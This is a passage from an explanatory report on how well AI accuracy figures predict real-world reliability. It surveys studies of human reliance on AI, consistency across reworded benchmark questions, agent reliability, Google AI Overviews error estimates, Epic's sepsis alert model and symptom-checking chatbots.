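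In the second and third experiments, Cohen and colleagues compared several ways of presenting AI answers, using questions chosen so that the AI was right on 6 out of 10. Adding probabilities or explanations to the answer made no significant difference to the accuracy of 100 students solving visual puzzles. Students who saw probabilities scored 60.5%. They would have scored 69.5% if the AI's choice had replaced theirs whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the next. The researchers worked out this rule after the experiment, so it would probably do less well on new puzzles, but the result suggests that the probabilities contained information the students didn't use.

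The results were quite different when 80 students used answers from ChatGPT-5 on verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test. The students scored 47% when they saw the model's probabilities, 48.5% when they saw only its answer and 72.5% when they saw its explanation. The model had often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities gave students little warning of errors, but students could check a written explanation for flaws. Even with explanations, they corrected fewer than half of the model's errors.

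### When to give way to the machine

Following a system more often is sometimes the right response to its accuracy figure. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the system is right with probability a, and the person is right with probability h. If their mistakes are independent, then when they disagree,

chance that the system is right = a(1 − h) ÷ [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

| Experiment | System's accuracy | People's accuracy alone | Chance that the system is right when they disagree |
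|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 87% | 51% | 86% |
| Moles | 80% | 53% | 78% |
| Incomes | 80% | 78% | 53% |

The middle row can be checked against the mole experiment, which recorded every disagreement. The system was right in 289 of 375, or 77%, which is very close to the calculated figure.

The AI systems for judging moles and guessing incomes were equally accurate, but people should respond to them differently. Someone judging moles would do well to defer to the AI in almost every disagreement, while for someone guessing incomes, it would hardly matter whether they deferred. To use an AI's accuracy figure properly, people also need a fair idea of their own accuracy. To do better than both the AI and their own unaided judgement, they need some further clue about the case.

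Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, which reanalyses earlier experiments. They distinguish between the loss caused by following a system too often or too rarely and the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. In the hotel-review experiment, they found that even an ideal decision-maker with access to the workers' own guesses would barely have beaten someone who always followed the classifier. The workers' main fault was therefore that they trusted it too little, so the experiment does not prove that a stated accuracy makes people trust AI too much.

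Guo and colleagues also found that workers who saw the 87% figure were better at choosing which labels to accept than workers who saw the heatmap. They suggest that people learned something from the figure about how the labels related to the truth. The result is hard to explain fully because the figure was the same for every review, but seeing it may have led people to doubt only the labels that looked most suspicious.

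The results differ when people are as accurate as the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people and the AI had similar accuracy on law school admission questions. People followed the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. People can use a single accuracy figure to correct how often they follow the AI, but they need information about each question to decide when to follow it.

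### How far the results apply to deployers

The people in these experiments were mostly crowd workers, students and local volunteers, working for minutes on tasks they had never done before. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans has a much better idea of when to overrule a machine. A purchasing manager deciding whether to buy an AI may never see a single answer, so the experiments are a better guide to how the manager's staff will respond to the answers than to how the manager will decide.

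Most of the experiments also tested different products from those that deployers buy. Only Bhattacharya and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues are known to have used language models, and participants usually saw a short answer, such as a label or a choice from a list. An employee with a chatbot sees several fluent paragraphs and often no confidence score. Chatbots might be expected to cause more trouble, because explanations in Cohen and colleagues' puzzles made students surer without making them more accurate. But the results on the law school questions are a reason to expect less trouble, at least where readers can follow the argument.

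In most of the experiments, the researchers also made sure the stated accuracy was true of the cases people would see. Behzad and colleagues picked 40 people so that their model was right about exactly 32 of them. Deployers usually have an accuracy figure measured on someone else's questions, so these experiments barely address the mistake of applying a rate to the wrong population.

These experiments give fairly good evidence that an overall accuracy figure affects people's general willingness to follow a system but doesn't help them find its mistakes. Some people seem to sense this without training. For *EUCA* (2021), Jin, Fan and colleagues interviewed 32 members of the public about the information they would want from an AI system. One, considering a tool for identifying birds, said, "Because AI has only 85% accuracy, I want to see similar ones."

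## Repeated tests of the same questions on the same model

Most benchmark scores come from asking a model each question once, so they can't show whether it would get the question right again. Several studies have asked models the same questions repeatedly, sometimes with different wording. Their results show where real models fall between the imaginary models A, which always gets the same questions right, and B, which gets different questions wrong each time.

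### The same question in different words

In October 2026, Faghih and colleagues published results for more than twenty language models on six benchmarks. They used a language model to reword each question, for example turning "What is the capital of France?" into "Which city is France's capital?" They discarded rewordings that were too close to the original, then used other models to check that the rest had the same meaning. Each remaining question had at least five wordings, usually seven to ten. To limit the effect of chance, they set each model to always choose its most probable next word.

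They then sorted the questions into those a model got right under every wording, under some wordings and under none. The table gives the median across models for each figure, so the last three columns don't add up to exactly 100%.

| Benchmark | Accuracy on the original wording | Right under every wording | Right under some | Right under none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 55.0% | 23.4% |
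| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 37.0% | 12.8% |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 23.5% | 15.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 23.6% | 6.6% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 19.7% | 2.2% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.0% | 93.5% |

The typical model got about 94% of the GSM8K questions right in their original wording, but only about 78% right in every wording. On TruthfulQA, the result depended on the wording for more than half the questions. Of those the typical model got right in their original wording, it got 65% wrong in at least one other. Most of the models could answer few of the SimpleQA questions in any wording, so the low figure for that benchmark isn't a sign of stability.

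Some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning of the question, but this probably explains less than half of the typical model's failures on reworded questions. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic checks on 2% to 3% of the rewordings they examined, and one faulty wording out of seven is enough to move a question into the "some" column. However, every model saw the same wordings, so a faulty one should have made nearly all of them fail. On GSM8K, the most consistent model failed in another wording on only 8% of the questions it had first got right, while the median across models was 18%.

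The shares also depend on how many wordings the researchers tried, because adding wordings can move questions into the "some" column but not out of it. A language model wrote the wordings, so they may differ from what real users would type.

An earlier study by the same team, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in tests of 13 models on four benchmarks. Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, but up to 47% of the sets of rewordings produced conflicting results. The researchers marked answers on the factual benchmarks as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of these conflicts were between a wrong answer and no answer.

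In the earlier study, GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of GSM8K questions right in the original wording and 89.7% on average across all the wordings. When the researchers took its most common answer to each question, it got 93.6% right. Taking the most common answer across several wordings can therefore recover much of the accuracy lost to an unlucky wording, although each extra wording adds to the cost.

### Models with nearly the same accuracy

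These differences matter most when a deployer is choosing between similar models. In the October study, Faghih and colleagues found 164 cases in which two models were within three percentage points of each other's accuracy on a benchmark. In 40 of these (24%), the more accurate model had the smaller fully reliable share (the share of questions it got right under every wording). The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 40. So for a deployer who needed answers that hold up under rewording, choosing the model with the slightly higher score would have been a clear mistake in about one case in ten.

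Which model is better can also depend on whether a failed attempt does any harm. Two small models from Meta, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, had almost the same average accuracy across different wordings of MMLU questions. Llama 3 was 10 percentage points more likely to get all of five wordings right, but 9.3 points less likely to get at least one of the five right. A programmer who can test each answer and try again would prefer Llama 3.1, while a company that sends answers straight to customers would prefer Llama 3. Only 11 of 118 pairs with nearly equal averages had one model ahead by more than two points on one of these measures and behind by more than two on the other.

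Accuracy is a much better guide when the gap between models is wide. On each benchmark, roughly 92% to 97% of all pairs of models were in the same order whether ranked by accuracy or by fully reliable share. A deployer choosing between a model with 60% accuracy and one with 90% hardly needs a rewording test to know which is more reliable, but would still need one to find out how reliable the better model is.

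### Rewording compared with asking again

A model's answers can also vary when the wording of a question stays the same. To compare this variation with the variation caused by rewording, Faghih and colleagues gave four models questions from three benchmarks, with each question worded seven ways. They collected five answers to each wording, using partly random word selection, as chatbots normally do.

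In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings of a question were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions right, so its answers rarely differed in correctness.

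Five answers were also less likely to all be correct when the question was worded five different ways than when the same wording was repeated. The difference ranged from 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points. Measuring all-k success by repeating one wording therefore tends to overestimate the model's reliability for people who word the question differently.

Measuring all-k success correctly takes some care. Suppose a model gets a question right in 8 of 10 attempts, and the evaluator wants the chance that three attempts would all succeed. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 56 ÷ 120, or 47%. In general, for c successes in n attempts,

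estimated all-k success = (ways to choose k of the c successes) ÷ (ways to choose k of the n attempts)

The evaluator then averages these estimates across questions. Milletarì and Kundu show that the shortcut, 0.8³ or 51%, is too high on average. They also warn against counting repeated attempts as new tasks. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, treating the 400 results as independent shrank the margin of error to about a third of its correct size.

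### Irrelevant text before the question

Benchmark questions are usually asked alone, but deployed systems often receive questions after a long document or conversation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) tested whether irrelevant text before a question affects the answer. Each model answered every question 20 times alone and 20 times after about 21,000 characters of meaningless made-up words.

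The table shows MMLU-Pro results for four of their eight models. The last two columns leave out the researchers' estimate of the change that chance alone would produce.

| Model | Accuracy without the text | Change in accuracy (points) | Average change per question, up or down (points) | Average fall on the worst-affected tenth of questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
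| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall accuracy barely changed because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others. For GPT-5.4, a 26-point fall would mean, for example, that it now answered a question correctly 54% of the time instead of 80%.

The most affected questions differed between models, so a deployer can't use one model's list of fragile questions for another. A model's success was more likely to change on questions where its results had already varied, but this earlier variation didn't predict whether it would get better or worse. Zhang and colleagues saw the same kind of instability in GPT-5.4 when they used random web pages or unrelated earlier questions instead of made-up words.

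In the main tests, the models' reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering) was switched off or set to its lowest level. More reasoning reduced the instability but didn't remove it, so the table probably overstates the instability for deployers who leave reasoning on.

### Whether bad answer keys explain the remaining errors

Researchers tend to blame a model's last few errors on a benchmark on flaws in the questions or answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested this by cleaning up questions from fifteen popular benchmarks. They inspected by hand every question that at least one of several leading models had got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory, such as one that mentioned ten cattle stalls and then twenty. They call the cleaned-up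 versions "platinum" benchmarks.

Faulty questions explained many of the errors, but rarely all of them. After the researchers removed 26 of the 300 questions in the GSM8K sample, the average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2. The average fell from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, but only from 16.6 to 15.0 on a test of what a pronoun refers to.

OpenAI's o1 had the lowest average error rate of the 24 models, but it still got 2 of the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions and 5 of the 195 pronoun questions wrong. These models date from January 2025 or earlier. More capable models generally made fewer errors, so current ones would probably do better on the same questions.

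Some of the remaining errors followed a pattern. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division when it was already a whole number. When asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 students need, it correctly calculated 737 and then answered 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. Three other models nearly always named the earlier event when asked which of two events happened second. A deployer who knows about this event-order fault can avoid such questions, as with model A's fixed errors. The rounding fault is harder to handle because the deployer would know which questions are risky but not which attempts will fail.

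### When an update raises the average

A new version of a model can score higher overall and still do worse on tasks that a particular deployer cares about. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training, using 507 tasks in five business settings such as retail and banking support. Average success rose in all five settings, by 4 to 15 percentage points. But the success rate on individual tasks rose for 291, fell for 126 and stayed the same for 90. Only 164 of these changes were statistically significant, so some of the 126 falls were probably due to chance.

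The extra training seems to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts was almost unchanged, while its chance of succeeding every time rose.

A change of settings can reduce reliability more than accuracy. When Faghih and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode in six Qwen3 models, average accuracy on MMLU fell by 3 points, but the fully reliable share fell by 10.9 points. The models got 25% of the questions right in more wordings than before and 32% in fewer. On GSM8K, both measures rose, and the fully reliable share rose faster than accuracy. A company that has checked a model on its own tasks would therefore need to repeat the check after an update or a change of settings.

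### Agents that carry out tasks

An AI agent given the same instruction twice can take different actions as well as give different answers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used twelve measures of reliability to test agents built on 15 models.

| Aspect of reliability | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
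| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, how well confidence separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The agents attempted each task five times. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 general tasks such as web research. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors.

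If p is the share of the five runs that succeed, the score for consistent outcomes is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five, 0.36 if it succeeds on four, and 0.04 if it succeeds on three. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks. An early version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave zero to any task with mixed results, so consistency figures quoted from that version are out of date. The researchers blocked several ways for agents to find the GAIA answers during the test, including websites that had copied them.

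Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly. They found moderate improvement in reliability on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

The comparison with accuracy is hard to interpret because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score for consistent outcomes. The least accurate agent in the tracker completed only 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, while the most accurate completed 80.0% and scored 0.85. Because inaccurate agents can already score this high, the score has little room to rise as accuracy improves.

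The tracker's figures for the best agents are also more encouraging than the researchers' summary suggests. The four most accurate agents scored between 0.81 and 0.87 for consistent outcomes, and the other eleven scored between 0.55 and 0.80. A score of 0.85 implies that two runs of the same task had different outcomes about 9% of the time, which is still a lot for an agent that issues refunds without supervision. A score of 0.55 implies a difference about 28% of the time.

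Faulty tools caused most agents little trouble, but rewording the instructions affected some of them much more. Agents kept between 76% and 96% of their usual accuracy after the rewording. Their confidence was often a poor guide to which tasks they had completed. The most accurate agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

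*Life After Benchmark Saturation* applied some of the same measures to agents that rerun the code behind scientific papers. Five agents, all based on OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, made five extra attempts at each task. These runs are the source of the link between accuracy and consistency mentioned in the first section. The link fits the pattern at the top of the Princeton tracker, but the evidence comes from a few closely related models that succeeded in 93% of their attempts.

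Those agents were also far too pessimistic, with an average stated confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence fell when more of their commands failed, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether they completed the task. If a deployer had sent every low-confidence result to staff, the staff would have checked mostly correct work.

The software that connects a model to its tools can change which tasks the model fails. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 82.1% of 39 tasks with each of two such programs, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the tasks. A deployer who replaces this software would need to test the agent again even if the benchmark score stays the same.

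### Consumer chatbots

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports a 2026 test in which the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading consumer chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions covered subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers, and Full Fact's staff marked a selection of the answers by hand. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases. In one of these, a chatbot completely abandoned the coherent answer it had been giving.

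Some chatbots also made errors that had less to do with consistency, such as presenting outdated information as current or giving the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot can give the same outdated answer every day, so getting the same reply twice is only weak evidence that it is correct. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are inconsistent in general. Companies can also update their chatbots at any time, so a change from one day to the next may be due to a new version or to chance.

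### The strongest current models

None of these benchmark studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which led the factual test in the section on selective prediction. The rewording studies mostly tested small or old models, and the newest was GPT-5.4-Mini. The newest large models with results are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested with reasoning switched off, which suggests that newer models may be less sensitive to irrelevant text.

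Stronger models should also be more consistent on questions they have nearly mastered, because an average near 100% leaves little room for inconsistency. As the section on probability theory showed, a model with a 90% average could succeed on all five attempts anywhere from 59% to 90% of the time. With a 99% average, the range is only 95% to 99%. But people tend to give stronger models harder work, and on tasks where a model succeeds 70% or 80% of the time, the range is wide again.

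Testing a current model for this need not take more queries than an ordinary benchmark run. Faghih and colleagues found that an evaluator can ask half the questions in two wordings each instead of asking all of them once. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, this nearly always estimated three figures to within five percentage points: average accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly in both wordings, and the share answered correctly in at least one.

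## Error rates measured after deployment

Error rates are much harder to measure in real use than in the repeated benchmark tests described in the previous section, because users' questions come without an answer key and the outcome depends on the user as well as the system. Researchers have tried to measure them for Google's AI search summaries, a hospital model that warns of sepsis, and chatbots that advise the public about symptoms.

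### Google's AI Overviews

Google places an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above the ordinary results of some searches. The New York Times asked the AI company Oumi to test these summaries on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions from the section on selective prediction. The Times published the results in April 2026, and the Miami Herald ran the same article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* The summaries answered 85% of the questions correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

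Oumi repeated a search several times if no Overview appeared, and analysed only those Overviews whose linked passages it could find. It used GPT-5 to judge the answers and its own model to check each sentence against the linked pages. An Overview counted as correct if it answered the question correctly, even if it contained a false statement about something else. Only 39% of the Overviews were both correct and fully supported by the linked pages.

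According to the article, the remaining 9% means Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This calculation assumes that every search produces an Overview and that Overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA questions.

The assumption that every search produces an AI Overview is false. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports that Google returned an Overview for 13.7% of 55,393 trending US searches run in March and April 2026. The share was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) assumes that half of all searches produce an Overview, which halves the hourly figure. The table shows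 how much the result depends on the two assumptions. The 2% error rate is only an illustration.

| Share of searches with an Overview | Wrong answers an hour if 9% are wrong | Wrong answers an hour if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 11 million |
| 50% | 26 million | 6 million |
| 13.7% | 7 million | 1.6 million |

Trending searches aren't typical either. More than half of the ones Xu and colleagues collected were about sport, so the share for all searches may differ noticeably from 13.7%.

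A Google spokesperson objected to the error rate, saying that SimpleQA contains mistakes and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Google prefers a version with checked answers and about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other. At a score of 91%, even that small difference could be a third of the 9% error rate.

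The objection about what people search for is more serious. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA's creators chose questions that at least one AI model had failed, and meant them for models without internet access. Ordinary searches may well be easier. They also differ in form, since nearly two-thirds of the Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected responded to searches that weren't phrased as questions.

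The error rate on ordinary searches could also be higher than 9%, because a fixed set of questions can't test how well Overviews handle recent news. The Times article describes a man in Toronto who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The Overview answered that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a news story about it.

Results can also be very different for questions that need more than a short fact. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) asked Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and got an Overview for 96.4% of them. A language model marked the Overviews using guides doctors had written for each question. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy. For 2,065 of the questions, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews made such a claim.

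Most of the accuracy points the health answers lost were for leaving something out, and 93.4% of the Overviews given a general check for factual errors passed it, so the 54.2% doesn't mean that 46% of the answers were false. The questions came from a benchmark of conversations with chatbots and were longer than typical searches. Combined scores for accuracy and completeness averaged 77% on the questions with the shortest marking guides and 36% on those with the longest, so a different mix of questions would have changed the overall result considerably.

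Estimates of how well the linked pages support the Overviews vary just as widely. Oumi found support for 67% of the claims in the Overviews it checked, while Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of 98,020 claims. The two teams used different questions and different AI judges, and it is unclear how much each contributed to the gap. An unsupported claim can also be true. Xu and colleagues found that the linked pages contradicted the claim, or conflicted with each other about it, in only 4.1% of cases.

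Critics who turned the 9% into an hourly count therefore applied a rate measured in one population to another, which is the third misreading described in the first section. Google would make the same mistake if it advertised the 91% as the reliability of its search summaries. The critics are probably right that the number of errors is very large, because even the lowest figure in the table is more than a million an hour. But Oumi's test can't show whether the true number is 2 million or 50 million an hour.

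Google could measure the error rate by drawing a random sample of real searches from its own records, so that common searches appear in proportion to how often people make them. It would need to save each Overview exactly as the user saw it, because the same search can produce a right answer and a wrong one seconds apart. People would then check every claim. If the error rate is near 9%, about 3,100 Overviews would be enough to measure it to within one percentage point. If Overviews appear as often as Xu and colleagues observed, collecting that many would take about 23,000 searches. Outside researchers don't have Google's records, but they could ask volunteers to share their searches.

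Such a sample still wouldn't show whether Overviews leave people better or worse informed. As The Decoder notes, Oumi didn't test whether users would have found better answers in the ordinary results.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that repeatedly gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold their hospital chose.

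Epic described the model's performance with the AUROC, the ranking measure from the section on selective prediction. Here it is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who doesn't, and guessing gives 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* says Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites.

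In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Tech Brew (2021) reported that the model was "only correct 63% of the time", but AUROC doesn't measure the share of alerts or predictions that are correct.

The figures that matter to a nurse responding to an alert were much lower. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of patients without sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays, or about 70 of every 1,000. The model flagged about 23 of these 70 patients in time and missed the other 47. It also flagged about 158 of the 930 patients without sepsis, so staff had to assess about eight flagged patients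 to find one with sepsis.

Epic's figures and Michigan's differed partly because each side defined a case of sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

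The choice of which predictions to count matters even more. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) scored the same model three ways on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
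| Only those before the criteria and before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids or certain tests. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The model could use some of the same orders to calculate its score, so much of its apparent skill came from the orders of doctors who already suspected sepsis. Before doctors had acted, the model did no better than guessing, which a hospital would have had no reason to expect from the 0.87 alone.

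Differences between patients also contributed to the gap. Epic had built the model with data from three other health organisations, and the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The meta-analysis found an AUROC of 0.65 across several hospital systems, so Michigan's result was not an isolated one. But because the definitions differed too, nobody can say how much of the original gap was due to differences between patients.

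Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it over 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Each system had first adjusted the model using data from its own past patients. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

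| Health system | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% |

The new version had a higher AUROC than the old one at all four sites, and its results were close to or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. Epic's figure was therefore a fair guide to the AUROC at these sites, but a poor guide to how often the alerts were right. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alerts were less likely to be right than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon, and MetroHealth's detection and false-positive rates had stayed the same, about half of its flagged patients would have had sepsis, instead of a fifth.

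The sites also needed very different thresholds to catch 60% of cases, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many more cases or received many more false alerts.

Even these predictive values overstate the chance that a single alert is right. They count a patient as flagged if the score passed the threshold at any time before sepsis began, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two ways of counting at three hospitals near Boston that hadn't adjusted the second version to their own patients. Counted by patient, the predictive value was 14.5%, or about six patients wrongly flagged for every one correctly flagged. Counted by prediction, with sepsis having to follow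 within eight hours, it was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Both counts are valid, and a manager planning staff for a sepsis ward might want the count by patient, but a nurse judging a single alert needs the count by prediction.

Alerts with a low predictive value can still be useful, since checking a patient does little harm compared with missing a case of sepsis. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, reports a study from MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University in which Epic's alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes, with no increase in harmful treatment. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study wasn't designed to measure the effect on patients' health, so it can't confirm or contradict that finding. Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

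### Members of the public asking about symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine having the symptoms, choose a response and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

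| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right response about as often as the control group but were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that a little under half of that group succeeded.

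The models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time during the conversations, compared with 95% when they worked alone. One reason is that users left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message was incomplete, and nine of those 16 users never supplied more symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

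Accuracy fell further between the conversation and the person's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct. People listed only 1.3 on average, and 39% of those were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The scoring contributed to the fall, because an answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, and a shorter list was less likely to include one.

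The two usual ways of testing a medical chatbot, exam questions and simulated patients, would not have predicted these results. The models did well on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the people with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did well in different scenarios from real people.

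One limitation of the study is that its participants weren't ill. Someone with a real headache could answer follow-up questions that the written scenario didn't cover, and might try harder. The data are also from 2024, and all three models are now more than two years old. Newer models would probably score higher on their own, but Bean and colleagues think it's unclear whether people using them would benefit. A model could avoid much of the loss if it asked about symptoms the user left out and recommended one clear course of action, which depends more on conversational skill than on medical knowledge.

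Medical training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### Telling the causes apart

Accuracy measured on a test may not hold after deployment because users ask different questions, a hospital has different patients, or a person has to act on the output. A deployer needs different evidence to detect each problem.

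A change in the mix of questions is the easiest difference between testing and use to correct for, if the deployer has separate results for each type of question. The correction can raise or lower the estimated error rate, since a benchmark of hard questions may make a system look worse than it will be in ordinary use. It doesn't work for types of question the benchmark left out, such as those about this morning's news.

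A hospital whose patients differ from the developer's needs local data. If only the base rate differs, the hospital can recalculate the predictive value from its own base rate and the model's detection and false-positive rates. But in the sepsis studies those rates changed too, because at some hospitals the model was worse at separating patients with sepsis from those without it. In that case the hospital has to run the model on its own patients and wait to see who develops sepsis. Before comparing its result with the developer's, it also has to define a case and decide which predictions count. Otherwise it may attribute to its patients a difference that comes from how cases and predictions were counted.

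Marking the system's answers doesn't show what people do with them. To measure that, Bean and colleagues had to give the models to people and score the people's decisions. The studies of AI Overviews didn't measure what readers went on to believe or do. Chandler cites Pew Research Center data in which people who saw an Overview clicked on one of its links in only 1% of visits, so most readers wouldn't have noticed if a linked page failed to support the answer.

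## Decisions in which an accuracy claim played a part

Universities have disciplined students partly because of an AI detector's score, and US regulators have acted against two companies over the accuracy figures they advertised. The records of these cases include the companies' claims and some of the measurements, but contain much less about how teachers, customers and hospitals understood the figures.

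### What Turnitin said about its detector

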